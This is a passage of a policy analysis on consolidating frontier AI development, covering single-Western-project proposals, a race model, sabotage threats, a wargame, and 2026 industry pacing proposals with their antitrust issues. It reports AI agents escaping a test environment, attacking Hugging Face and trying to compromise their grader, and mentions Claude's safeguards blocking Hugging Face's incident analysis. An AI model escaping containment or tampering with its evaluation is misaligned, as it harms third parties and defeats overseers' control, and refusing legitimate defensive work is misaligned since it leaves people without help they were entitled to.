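Defence work is harder for newcomers to enter. Anthropic's Top Secret clearance took 18 months of vetting, which a young company must pay for before it earns anything from classified contracts. Newcomers have also learned that a company that refuses a contract term can lose more than the contract. Anthropic had billions of dollars of other revenue and could afford to fight in two courts, but a start-up that depended on the Pentagon and its contractors would probably have had to give in.

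Congress could reduce that risk. In July 2026 a defence bill included a ban on designating a domestic company a supply chain risk for declining contract terms, according to *dispatch from anthropic v department of war summary judgment* (2026), a spectator's account of a hearing before Judge Lin. Under such a law, a small developer that refused the Pentagon's terms would lose only the Pentagon as a customer.

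## Proposals for a single Western project

Washington's dealings with AI companies have left several developers competing at the frontier. Some people want to replace these developers with a single project that the American government would lead or closely supervise, and that would train the most capable models for the whole Western bloc. No other proposal would consolidate computing power as much, because one organisation would decide how to use the bloc's best chips. Nobody has set up such a project, so the evidence consists of plans, arguments, a mathematical model and a wargame.

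### The main versions

The best-known proposal came from the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. It made 32 recommendations in November 2024, and MeriTalk reports that the top one was for Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. In *U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative* (2024), an online discussion, one reader quotes the Commission's call for multiyear contracts for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. The Commission also wanted the Pentagon to give AI equipment the highest priority rating, which obliges suppliers to fill those orders before others. Although the Commission invoked the Manhattan Project, its plan would have paid existing companies and left open whether they would have to merge.

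A few months earlier, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner had predicted in his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the American government would be running some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028, because he thought no start-up could handle superintelligence. He imagined a joint venture between the government, the big cloud companies and the AI developers. The date he gave has not passed, but two years after the Commission's report private companies still run all the leading American projects.

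*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield 2024, posted online in July 2025) gives the most detailed account of how one project could replace several. The United States would form a public–private partnership with allies such as Britain, Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands, and with companies such as Nvidia, TSMC, Microsoft and OpenAI. Belfield models this on the F-35 fighter programme, in which allies shared the cost and received access according to their contributions. That programme is also notorious for delays and overspending.

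The partnership would start by promising to buy the next generation of AI chips, since companies would already have ordered the current one. It would build a cluster, train one frontier model and, if that went well, repeat this at a larger scale every year or two. In a later phase, chipmakers would sell their newest chips to the partnership first, and perhaps to nobody else for a time. After training its model, the partnership could resell the chips to licensed companies and public bodies. Governments would not need to ban private frontier training, because nobody else would have the hardware for it. Belfield acknowledges that this would reduce Western frontier development "from perhaps four projects to perhaps one".

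Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes that member countries ban all frontier AI training outside a joint project. The research organisation models the project on Intelsat, the international body that ran communications satellites. The United States would hold 52 per cent of the equity, eight other founding members would share 15 per cent, and countries that agreed to stop training frontier models would share 10 per cent. The project would sell the remaining 23 per cent to later members and investors. It would hire one or more companies to do the training and pay for runs perhaps three or ten times larger than they could otherwise manage.

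The voting rules would give Washington control of ordinary decisions, which need a simple majority. Major decisions, such as releasing a model's weights, need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. If every share carried a vote, the United States and all eight other founders would together have 67 per cent, just over the two-thirds needed. Washington could therefore block any decision, while its partners could block only major ones. Forethought would also give every founder's leaders a switch to shut down the data centres. Half of the data centres would be in the United States, so the switches there would have to keep working even if American troops entered the buildings.

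Some people want to take AI development away from private companies for reasons other than fear of China. In November 2026 the journalist Spencer Ackerman argued in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* that the government should seize the AI companies without paying for them, because they are dangerous and are embedding themselves in the security state.

The Trump administration has compared its AI effort to the Manhattan Project but has not united AI development in a single project. In a newspaper column that Al Bayan carried in Arabic, the historian Adam Tooze writes that the White House has linked its Genesis AI initiative to the Manhattan Project. He finds the comparison unhelpful because the Manhattan Project was government-run industrial policy, which this administration opposes, whereas today's AI effort is run by businessmen who have large conflicts of interest and increasingly depend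 on Wall Street for money. Gibbons (2026) likewise argues in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy.

The amounts of money also differ greatly. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, the Manhattan Project consumed 0.4 per cent of American GDP. The same share of today's roughly $30 trillion economy would be about $120 billion, little more than half of what Amazon alone planned to invest in 2026.

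### What one project would do to computing power

By Epoch AI's estimates, a single project with all the chips that the five leading American developers used at the end of 2025 would have had 3.5 times as much computing power as OpenAI, the largest user among them.

The compute used to train notable AI systems doubled about every six months until 2023. At that pace, the 3.5-fold gain from merging the developers, about 1.8 doublings, would have brought forward the largest possible training run by about eleven months. This is probably an upper limit, because developers use many of their chips to serve customers, and the project would have to cut off those customers to get the full gain. The gain would also happen only once, because after the merger the project's computing power would grow no faster than the supply of chips.

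An American project would not need to pool compute just to have more than China. OpenAI alone was using more chips than all Chinese companies combined owned, although Chinese companies also rented chips abroad.

Economies of scale were once a stronger argument for a single project. Belfield expected a frontier cluster to cost hundreds of billions of dollars by about 2030, so that building one would mean "betting the company", and thought a trillion-dollar cluster would probably need state money. But by October 2026, five American companies had together signed more than $3 trillion of future commitments. Although no single cluster costs that much, companies have raised far more money than seemed likely in 2024. The case for a single project now has to rest mainly on security and safety, or on the rivalry itself.

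The bargain behind such a project would be larger than any between Washington and the AI companies so far. Governments could offer land, permits, electricity, protection against spies and priority access to chips. Companies would bring engineers, experience running large clusters and much of the money. Belfield thinks full nationalisation is very unlikely, because buying the companies would cost trillions of dollars and seizing them would provoke strong legal and political opposition. Executives hold much of their wealth in company shares, and technology companies made up about a third of the value of the S&P 500. Company heads could therefore refuse a bad offer, so the government would have to let them profit.

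Allies would also have some power to refuse. The chip supply depends on ASML and TSMC, so the Dutch and Taiwanese governments could threaten to support a rival project without the United States. Belfield questions how credible this threat is, because Taiwan, Japan and South Korea rely on American protection against China.

Developers outside the project would lose access to the best chips, as the fifth premise predicts. Under Belfield's plan they could still build smaller models and buy used chips, but they would get each chip generation a year or two late. Forethought's version would make frontier training illegal for them whatever chips they had. These restrictions would be deliberate, since both plans aim to stop competing frontier projects.

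### Four effects of merging the developers

*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (Forethought, 2024), by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, is the most careful assessment of whether a single Western project would be a good idea. It considers what would change if the government merged the Western developers or shut down all but one. Hadshar and Davidson call it a rough research note and say they are less confident in it than in their usual work.

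A single project would reduce racing between Western companies. A company that fears its competitors has a reason to release a model before testing it properly, and a single project would have no domestic competitors. Hadshar and Davidson think this benefit is smaller than it looks. Teams inside a large project can also race each other. Regulation could restrain companies without merging them, and companies might agree to slow down together. Competition can also make companies safer, because they look for faults in each other's models and publish safety research to appear more responsible.

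The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. If pooled computing power gave the United States a longer lead, the country could pause when AI became dangerous without falling behind. But China might merge its own developers in response, and perhaps do so more efficiently. A single project might also be slower than expected, because it would bring more bureaucracy and less variety in research. Beijing could try to hold it back, for example by blockading Taiwan. Even with a long lead, the US government might not pause, because it would find it politically difficult to stop halfway after justifying the project by the need to beat China.

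A single project would probably concentrate power further in three ways, although it is unclear by how much. The project would have more resources than any single company, and no competitor would be skilled enough to expose its misconduct. Ordinary users would probably have worse access to advanced AI, because a monopoly has less reason to sell its best models cheaply. The government would also be closer to the project, because a president has limited time to deal with AI companies and can control one organisation more easily than five. Hadshar and Davidson worry in particular that a small group could give the project's AI systems secret loyalties and use them to seize power.

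Good design could limit these dangers. The project could let many companies adapt its models and compete to sell them, or Congress could restrict how the project uses its money. But somebody would have to enforce these limits, because a monopoly that broke its rules would not lose customers to competitors, as a company does when it stops selling good products.

The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic illustrates this worry. The Pentagon could switch to other companies' models, and Anthropic could rely on revenue from its other customers while it went to court. Under a single project, the whole bloc would depend on one developer, and that developer would have no other customers to fall back on if it refused an order.

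A single project could make AI models easier or harder to steal. It would have fewer systems to protect and could use the government's best defences. Belfield reports that no AI company in 2024 met the third of RAND's five security levels, so none could reliably keep out criminal gangs, let alone a state. Reaching the top levels would require intrusive vetting and work in sealed rooms, which few companies would impose on their staff unless the government made all their competitors do the same. But a project holding all the best models would be a more tempting target, and foreign spies would start sooner. The Manhattan Project was also centralised, and the physicist Klaus Fuchs passed its secrets to the Soviet Union.

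Hadshar and Davidson conclude that if merging Western AI projects makes their models harder to steal but more attractive targets, it would do more to keep the models away from terrorists and small states than from China. China has the means to mount a serious attack and would have an even stronger motive.

### Their conclusion and the objections to it

They think it is very unclear whether a merger would be good or bad, but their best guess is that it would probably do more harm than good because it would concentrate power. They also think the difference between a good and a bad single project is much larger than the difference between having one project and having several, so they recommend improving both scenarios, for example through better security and ways of detecting secret loyalties.

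One objection to their best guess concerns the danger of AI itself. If a single badly designed system could cause a catastrophe that no other AI could prevent, every additional project adds another chance of building it. Suppose each project has a 5 per cent chance of building such a system and the chances are independent. One project then carries a 5 per cent risk, and five projects carry

1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 23 per cent

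This calculation probably exaggerates the difference, because companies use similar methods and are likely to succeed or fail together. A rushed government project could also be riskier than a careful company. But anyone who thinks the danger of losing control of AI is high should give this argument a lot of weight. Concentrated power in human hands is also a smaller worry if people are likely to lose control of the AI anyway. Hadshar and Davidson put the danger of losing control below 10 per cent, and say they have not modelled how it compares with the danger of concentrated power.

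The argument about security has a similar weakness. A thief needs to break into only one project, so several projects are only as secure as the worst-defended one. Hadshar and Davidson see no reason in principle why the government could not secure all of them, but they admit that they are not security experts. They also say they could be wrong if China has too few chips to speed up much. American export controls make that more plausible now than when Hadshar and Davidson wrote. If so, a merger would lengthen the American lead.

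The comparison also depends on whether merging speeds up AI. If it does, a single project would reach dangerous capabilities sooner, and the government would have less time to prepare. Several slower projects might race each other harder, but they could give regulators and safety researchers another year.

Forethought's 2026 note is more favourable to one kind of merger, an international project. It tentatively prefers this to both an American government project and regulated private companies, because allied governments would demand checks on American power. Its main concerns are bureaucracy, the novelty of the arrangement and, again, the concentration of power. Belfield reaches a similar view by ranking private, national and allied projects on seven qualities. The allied project comes first on five, including safety and legitimacy, second on security and last on feasibility. These rankings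 are Belfield's own judgements, and the allied project's other advantages depend on whether it can be started at all.

Hadshar and Davidson also reject the argument that a merger is coming anyway, so that governments should start early and do it well. They agree that rising costs will reduce the number of projects, but not necessarily to one. If AGI brings in revenue R and costs C to train, two projects can share the market and still cover their costs as long as

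R ÷ 2 > C, or R > 2C

The true threshold is probably higher, because competition lowers prices and so reduces total revenue. Even so, this is a useful test of the economies-of-scale argument. High costs alone do not produce a monopoly when the market is large enough. Governments can also work closely with several companies, as the Pentagon does with weapons makers.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a mathematical model that helps address whether a longer lead makes AI safer. In the model, teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

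A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins and its AI works, and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. If another team succeeds, the payoff is 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team with e = 0 does not care who wins, while a team with e = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that everyone knows everyone's capability and that the leader is ahead of its nearest rival by D. If the leader chooses safety s, the rival can overtake it only by cutting its own safety to just below s − D. Winning that way is worth about s − D to the rival. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The rival therefore stays behind as long as

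s − D ≤ s(1 − e), which simplifies to s ≤ D/e

The leader wants to be as safe as possible without tempting the rival to overtake, so it chooses s = D/e, or complete safety if D is larger than e. Armstrong and colleagues give the same result.

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.8, the leader's safety is 0.25. To win, the rival would have to cut its own safety to 0.05, for a payoff of 0.05. If it lets the leader win, its payoff is 0.25 × (1 − 0.8), which is also 0.05, so the rival gains nothing by overtaking. The table shows what happens when the lead or the enmity changes.

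| Situation | Lead | Rival's enmity | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate Western projects | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 75% |
| West pools and doubles its lead | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 50% |
| Rival pools too and restores the old gap | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 75% |
| West pools and the rival becomes as hostile as possible | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 60% |
| No pooling, but the rival's enmity halves | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 50% |

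Pooling makes the race safer only if the rival doesn't match it. If the rival pools more effectively than the West and narrows the gap to 0.1, the leader's safety drops to 0.125, lower than if nobody had pooled. The result in this model therefore also depends on how China responds, which Hadshar and Davidson are unsure about.

Halving the rival's enmity improves safety as much as doubling the lead. The rival's enmity is what matters because the leader is trying not to provoke the rival into taking risks. This supports Belfield's argument for including allies, which is that Beijing would fear a surprise attack less from a joint project because Washington would find it hard to secretly persuade allies and companies to take part in the attack. But if a merger looked like a bid for domination, the rival's enmity would rise and cancel some of the gain.

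The number of teams matters as well. Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. A low μ means that cutting corners helps a team more than skill does. When μ is less than e, the average chance of disaster among n teams that know one another's capabilities is

1 − μ/(e(n + 1))

With μ = 0.6 and e = 0.8, the risk is 89 per cent with six teams and 75 per cent with two. Merging five American developers into one, with a single Chinese competitor, would reduce the number of teams from six to two. But the formula assumes the same enmity between all teams, as if OpenAI feared Google's success as much as China's. If American companies are less hostile to each other than to China, merging them would reduce the risk by less than these figures suggest.

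The percentages mean little, since nobody can measure safety or enmity on these scales. The results also depend on strong assumptions: that each unit of safety reduces speed by one unit, that there is one winner, that a disaster is equally bad for everyone, and that the leader uses its whole lead for precautions. But some safety research makes models more useful, and a government under political pressure to win by as much as possible might use its lead to go faster.

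Armstrong and colleagues also found that the race is safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. With the same numbers and two teams, the risk is 62.5 per cent without this knowledge and 75 per cent with it. This weakens the case for inspections, a common remedy, because inspections that reassure a rival could also show it exactly how close it is to catching up. They may still be worthwhile if they reduce enmity enough.

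The rival in this model can respond only by taking more risks with its own AI. A real government could attack the leader's.

### The threat of sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues consider that threat the main reason not to build a single project. They describe the Commission's plan as a desert compound to which the government would direct AI chips, staffed by top researchers, many of them necessarily Chinese nationals. The compound would be visible to satellites and vulnerable to missiles. They argue that China would not wait for the United States to finish, because success would leave China at America's mercy, and an American loss of control over the AI would endanger China too.

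"Superintelligence Strategy" calls the resulting standoff "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A rival could begin by spying, then secretly interfere with training, for example by corrupting data or bribing an insider. If that failed, it could openly launch cyberattacks on the cooling or power systems, and finally bomb the data centre. Training runs often go wrong for innocent reasons, which would make early sabotage hard to prove. Building data centres deep underground would take three to five times as long as ordinary construction and could cost hundreds of billions of dollars, and spies and hackers could still get in.

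In the race model, sabotage would shorten the lead created by pooling. If attacks cut the lead from 0.4 to 0.1, the leader would be less safe than before the merger. Hendrycks and colleagues think the fear of attack would deter both countries from seeking such a lead, as long as each side knew what the other would do. They therefore recommend that governments agree on what would provoke an attack, build data centres far from cities and allow inspections to show which sites serve only ordinary customers.

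However, this argument applies to any project that comes close to superintelligence, whoever owns it, so keeping several companies would not remove the threat. Having several might make sabotage less effective, because an attacker would have to stop all of them. The argument against a single project is therefore mostly that it would be easier to attack and would look more threatening.

It is also uncertain whether a government would carry out the threat. To bomb an American data centre, Beijing would have to attack a nuclear power while guessing how close the project was to succeeding. Iran did strike Amazon's data centres in the UAE in March 2026, but it was already at war. Covert sabotage seems more likely, but it might only delay a project that had spare computing power.

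Fear of sabotage could also concentrate control without a merger. If officials thought foreign agents were trying to corrupt training runs, they would have reason to vet engineers and station security staff in private data centres. The companies would still compete for customers, but all would depend on the same officials.

### What happened in a wargame

No country has tried any of these proposals, so the closest thing to observation is a role-playing game called Intelligence Rising. Teams act as the American and Chinese governments and as companies such as Alphabet, Microsoft, Baidu and Tencent. Each turn represents two years, and the teams divide their researchers and computing power between making AI more capable and making it safe. Facilitators decide the results, often by rolling dice. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* reports what three facilitators saw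 in 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024.

Companies usually sided with their own governments, so two national blocs formed. The Chinese government and its company often played almost as one team and planned their moves together. American companies commonly wanted light regulation or other favours in return for cooperation, and they acted behind their government's back much more often than Chinese companies did. In quite a few games, an American company agreed to develop autonomous weapons in exchange for resources or favourable policy. This is close to the elite bargain that Buchanan and Collins recommend, except that the companies often cheated.

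Single projects appeared late, if at all. In the middle of the game, American companies sometimes formed a joint body for safety research or a partnership with the government. Near the end, China often nationalised its company, while American companies joined a public–private partnership. Under these partnerships, the companies often still decided when to release the final AI, and the government protected them with its armed forces. American players very rarely used the Defense Production Act to take over a company. The facilitators thought nationalisation coordinated safety best, especially alongside an international agreement, but deception could still make those agreements collapse.

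The games give some support to the warning about sabotage. In quite a few of them, the trailing bloc attacked the leading one to stop it from finishing. Cyberattacks were common, and a team that had fallen behind in research could catch up by stealing a model. In about a third of the more recent games, China moved to seize Taiwan's chip factories, which slowed Western companies but didn't stop them.

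These results are weak evidence about real governments. The facilitators helped design the game, ran it and wrote the account, and they had filled in records for only 17 of the 43 games. Most sessions took place in Britain or online, so probably few players had experience of Chinese politics. Some findings also follow from the rules. When the American team tries to nationalise a company, it has to pass an extra test that represents opposition in Congress or a legal challenge. Full nationalisation was therefore rare in the United States partly because the designers assumed it would be difficult.

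In almost every game, the facilitators offered the team about to release the most advanced AI a chance to wait because of safety concerns. No team ever took it, even though at least 39 of the 43 games included players who worked on AI or were training to do so. The game's rules do not explain this result as easily. Players might have been more reckless than real leaders would be because their careers and countries were not at stake, but real leaders would also face pressure from investors, voters and generals to go ahead.

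## American AI companies' proposals to slow down together

Unlike the players in the wargames, the heads of several AI companies said in autumn 2026 that they wanted to slow down, as long as their competitors and China could not take advantage. Their proposals therefore call for action by other companies and Washington, and the terms could determine who may train frontier models.

### Amodei's two essays

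In June, Anthropic said the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause AI development. A day earlier, OpenAI argued that democratic governments, not private companies acting alone, must determine the rules, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

Anthropic went further on 12 September, when its chief executive published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026). The essay gives two reasons for slowing down. AI has been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it increasingly helps build its own successors. And in July OpenAI lost control of AI agents during a test. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide for companies, reports that about 1,200 agents escaped from their isolated test environment. Hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and the agents also tried to compromise the system grading them.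 The damage was small, but Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over computers across the internet.

Amodei saw little point in slowing down in 2023, because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. He thinks an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk. Under his plan, companies would let independent evaluators work inside them with access like an employee's. Companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and governments would seek an understanding with China. Miller (2026) reports in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, endorsed versions of this plan within hours. The AI Daily Brief counted over 1,100 signatures on a letter from staff at the leading companies about the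 lack of tools for deliberately setting the pace.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, still calls a full pause "infeasible and undesirable" but asks Congress to write five principles into law:

1. Companies assess a frontier model's risks before they train it or use it internally, as well as before they release it.
2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders test the models, and regulators can block a dangerous one.
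3. Independent evaluators work inside every frontier developer.
4. Companies wait 60 to 90 days before they use a new frontier model to improve future ones.
5. Regulators can stop the training or use of a model whose abilities pass set limits without matching progress in safeguards.

The waiting period is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Even if training a new model took no time, a 90-day wait would allow only about four rounds of improvement a year, and a 60-day wait about six. Anthropic has begun with a 14-day wait, which would allow 26, so its version works more as a trial than as a limit.

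Anthropic also postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects and has fixed over 18,000 internal security issues. The delay matters because the leading American AI companies are often only a few months apart.

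Outsiders cannot check the delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day training starts. The company had also mentioned a delay of more than a month as a risk to investors in its October filing for a stock market listing. A false statement there would have carried legal risk, so the delay is probably real. The 14-day wait is harder to trust because it exempts safety and security research, and Anthropic decides which projects qualify.

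### The condition about China

American companies can slow down only by as much as they lead China, according to the September essay. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, quotes Amodei's reason, that Chinese projects could "militarily dominate democracies" if they took the lead. Amodei therefore wants to lengthen the American lead while using some of it to slow down. According to InfoCom's Greek report *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), he wants Washington to block shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China and cut off remote access from China to data centres, which the export rule of 16 November had already restricted. He also wants it to act against distillation, the training of a model on a stronger model's answers.

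Anthropic had argued for protecting the American lead in compute before it called for a slowdown, so it did not invent this condition for its slowdown proposal. But the condition also benefits the company commercially, because cheap Chinese models compete with Claude.

### OpenAI's limits and how to measure them

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed on 22 November that developers agree on limits they will not cross until they can monitor AI better. The limits would rest largely on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next token in a text. OpenAI tracks its logarithm:

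L = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) ÷ n

Here pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, and perplexity is e raised to the power L. A perplexity of 2 means the model's average uncertainty equals that of a choice between two equally likely tokens. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* gives OpenAI's scores. The table converts them, assuming natural logarithms, as is usual.

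| Model | L | Perplexity | What OpenAI observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.7 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.5 | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| A later, upgraded model | 0.76 | 2.1 | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| Models to come | 0.68–0.70 | 2.0 | Not yet known |

Small changes in the score have come with large changes in ability, and Pachocki said nobody could have predicted at which scores new abilities would appear. He thinks a burst of advances in training methods could come as soon as 2027.

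On 30 November, the day of Amodei's second essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made this the basis of a broader proposal. They want limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, which society could relax as confidence in safety grows. Developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each threshold, starting with the ability to monitor their models. They argue that humans might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were far beyond their understanding. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, at a "real competitive cost", without knowing whether its competitors followed comparable standards. According to Infobae's *OpenAI sobre la superinteligencia* (2026), Altman and Brockman want shared standards so that careful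 companies do not fall behind, and say they favour a market in which many companies can succeed.

Perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, may be a poor basis for limits. A company facing a limit would want its model to score badly, and could probably manage that by leaving text like that in the test out of training. A limit could also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers and can make it much more capable without making it better at predicting text. OpenAI had paused this kind of training after the July incident.

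The choice of measure affects the companies differently, because whichever is ahead on it has to stop first. That gives each company a reason to prefer a measure on which its competitors are ahead, although there is no evidence that OpenAI chose perplexity for that reason. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* would prefer a limit on risk, which independent assessors would enforce. Its example is a ceiling of 1 per cent existential risk per month for each company. Over a year, a company at that ceiling would run a risk of

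1 − 0.99¹² ≈ 11 per cent

so a number that sounds strict can permit a great deal of danger.

### When an agreement to slow down is illegal

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as fixing prices or simply limiting output, as illegal whatever the motive. They judge others under the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. Holland & Knight warns that a court could see a joint slowdown as a limit on output, in which case a safety argument probably wouldn't save the agreement. Companies would face less legal risk if they invested jointly in safety research while each set its own development schedule.

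In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a safety defence from the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had forbidden its members to bid against each other on price. The society argued that cheap engineering would endanger the public, but the Court would not accept that competition itself was the danger. AI companies would be making an uncomfortably similar argument if they promised to slow down because racing is unsafe.

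The National Cooperative Research and Production Act already gives joint research some antitrust protection. Courts must judge research ventures under the rule of reason, and companies that notify the government face lower damages if they lose. But the act generally does not cover companies' promises to limit their own separate research, which is the main purpose of a pacing agreement.

Amodei has asked for a "narrow waiver" for certain safety conversations. Most of the specialists who answered a survey for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal antitrust exemption, partly because industries have often used safety as a pretext for standards that hurt competitors. Many would welcome guidance, such as a letter in which the Justice Department says whether it intends to challenge a particular plan. The department could issue such a letter quickly and withdraw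 it easily, but only a statute could also protect companies from lawsuits by customers or competitors.

Congress could avoid the antitrust problem by setting the limits itself, because companies that obey a law are not making an agreement with one another. Amodei's November principles would work this way, so they would require much less relief from antitrust law than the voluntary coordination he proposed in September.

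### Would the rules shut out newcomers?

The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that a slowdown would let the leading companies cut their spending on training without fear that a more aggressive competitor would overtake them. It also compares embedded evaluators to the published prices that railway cartels once lobbied for, which let members catch anyone who secretly undercut them. The comparison is apt because a promise to slow down is credible only if somebody can detect cheating, and the same inspections would let a cartel enforce its agreement. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to Amodei's influence in particular because Anthropic was leading the competition for customers while it prepared to sell shares.

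Slowing down would also reduce the leading companies' advantage. The 60-to-90-day wait would apply to companies with a new frontier model, so a challenger three months behind could use the time to catch up. A limit on capability would stop the leader from advancing while others reached the same level. Start-ups that build on existing models would not need to comply.

Compliance would be expensive for a newcomer that did reach the frontier. Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator, according to The American Conservative. That is $200 million a year, less than 1 per cent of Anthropic's annualised revenue in early 2026 but more than most start-ups could afford. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the blog thezvi, worries instead that the large companies could satisfy the rules on paper without becoming safer.

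Developers of open models have more to lose. Leavy (2026) points out in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* that Amodei's plan assumes an owner can withdraw a model if something goes wrong, but nobody can withdraw a model that others have already downloaded. A law based on such a plan could keep open models, and the small cloud companies that sell access to them, away from the frontier. Open models also proved useful in the July incident, when Claude's safeguards prevented Hugging Face from using Claude to analyse the attack and the company turned to GLM, an open Chinese model.

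### Would China catch up?

Many people expect China to keep its pace and take the lead if American companies slow down. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese developers are 6 to 7 months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not learn from American models. The 6-to-7-month estimate is based mainly on Epoch AI's comparison of release dates. It may understate the American lead, because American companies often wait months to release their best models.

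The larger number comes from an estimate by the Institute for Progress. The leading American developers have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, which by past trends should give them a lead of about 13 months. The institute estimates that distillation lets the Chinese developers make up about 6.5 months of that. ChinaTalk thinks Chinese companies gain a little more in other ways, such as buying training data cheaply after American companies have paid full price for it.

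These figures allow a rough estimate of how a slowdown would affect the American lead. Sixteen times the compute is four doublings, so each doubling corresponds to about 13 ÷ 4 = 3.25 months. The table shows the lead if American developers gave up part of their compute. One column assumes that Chinese developers always gain 6.5 months from American models, and the other assumes that they always recover half the lead.

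| Compute the Americans keep | Ratio to China | Lead without learning | Lead if China gains 6.5 months | Lead if China recovers half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 16 to 1 | 13 months | 6.5 months | 6.5 months |
| Half | 8 to 1 | 9.75 months | 3.25 months | 4.9 months |
| A quarter | 4 to 1 | 6.5 months | 0 | 3.25 months |

American companies could therefore give up half of their compute and probably stay ahead, but giving up three-quarters might end their lead. ChinaTalk likewise concludes that restrictions on compute would shrink the lead without ending it, so the United States could regulate without first reaching an agreement with China. The past trend may not hold, though. If AI does more of the research, extra chips could speed up progress more than they used to, and giving them up would shrink the lead more.

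Companies could also keep building new models but release them later. If they held each model back for another six months, Chinese developers would wait that much longer to learn from it, so the American lead might hold or even grow. But this would not slow the companies' internal progress, which is what worries Amodei. It would also keep the best models from American start-ups and universities for longer, so the delay that best protects the lead over China would widen the gap between the largest developers and everyone else in the bloc.

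Leavy's argument is not only about the lead in months, because Leavy thinks a country can also win by supplying the open models that everyone else builds on. Users downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models three billion times in six months even though Chinese models were behind the frontier. American restrictions on open models would help Qwen no matter how long the lead was.

### Washington's refusal and its accord

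President Trump rejected a slowdown almost at once. On 14 September he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, and added, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Vice President JD Vance thought companies begging for regulation looked like "a bit of a Trojan horse", according to CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* (2026). Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, attributes Trump's refusal to his desire to win the rivalry with China with as little regulation as possible.

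Two weeks later Trump unveiled the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the administration's new name for AI in general. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* describes it as a one-page voluntary document. Signatories agree to monitor their models, have an internal team check the controls, bring in an outside auditor and appoint a board committee to oversee these measures. The accord sets no limit on speed or compute.

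Who signed the agreement matters more for competition than its terms. Executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and xAI signed, representing the five leading American developers whose chip use Epoch AI estimated. Jensen Huang of Nvidia was the sixth signatory. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Lisa Su of AMD attended the White House discussion but did not sign. Only the signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, which the government may later turn into law.

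### A slower race or a closed group?

The proposals would weaken the race among American companies but preserve the one with China. A longer American lead would leave more time for safety work, so companies that want to slow down have a reason to support every measure that holds China back. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times called Amodei's plan a "Cold War playbook", according to CoinGape's *China Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Plan as "Cold War Playbook"*, and China's foreign ministry criticised "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". Bauschard warns that an overwhelming American lead could make China think it is running out of time to act, and so provoke the conflict the lead was meant to prevent.

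No company has gained computing power from these proposals so far. If companies did limit their training, they might free some chips for other customers, unless they used those chips to serve more of their own. Under the proposed bargain, companies would accept inspections and a slower pace in return for antitrust protection from Washington, rules that bind reluctant competitors and tighter controls on China. The US–China rivalry has mainly hindered this deal, because Trump refuses to slow down while China is competing.

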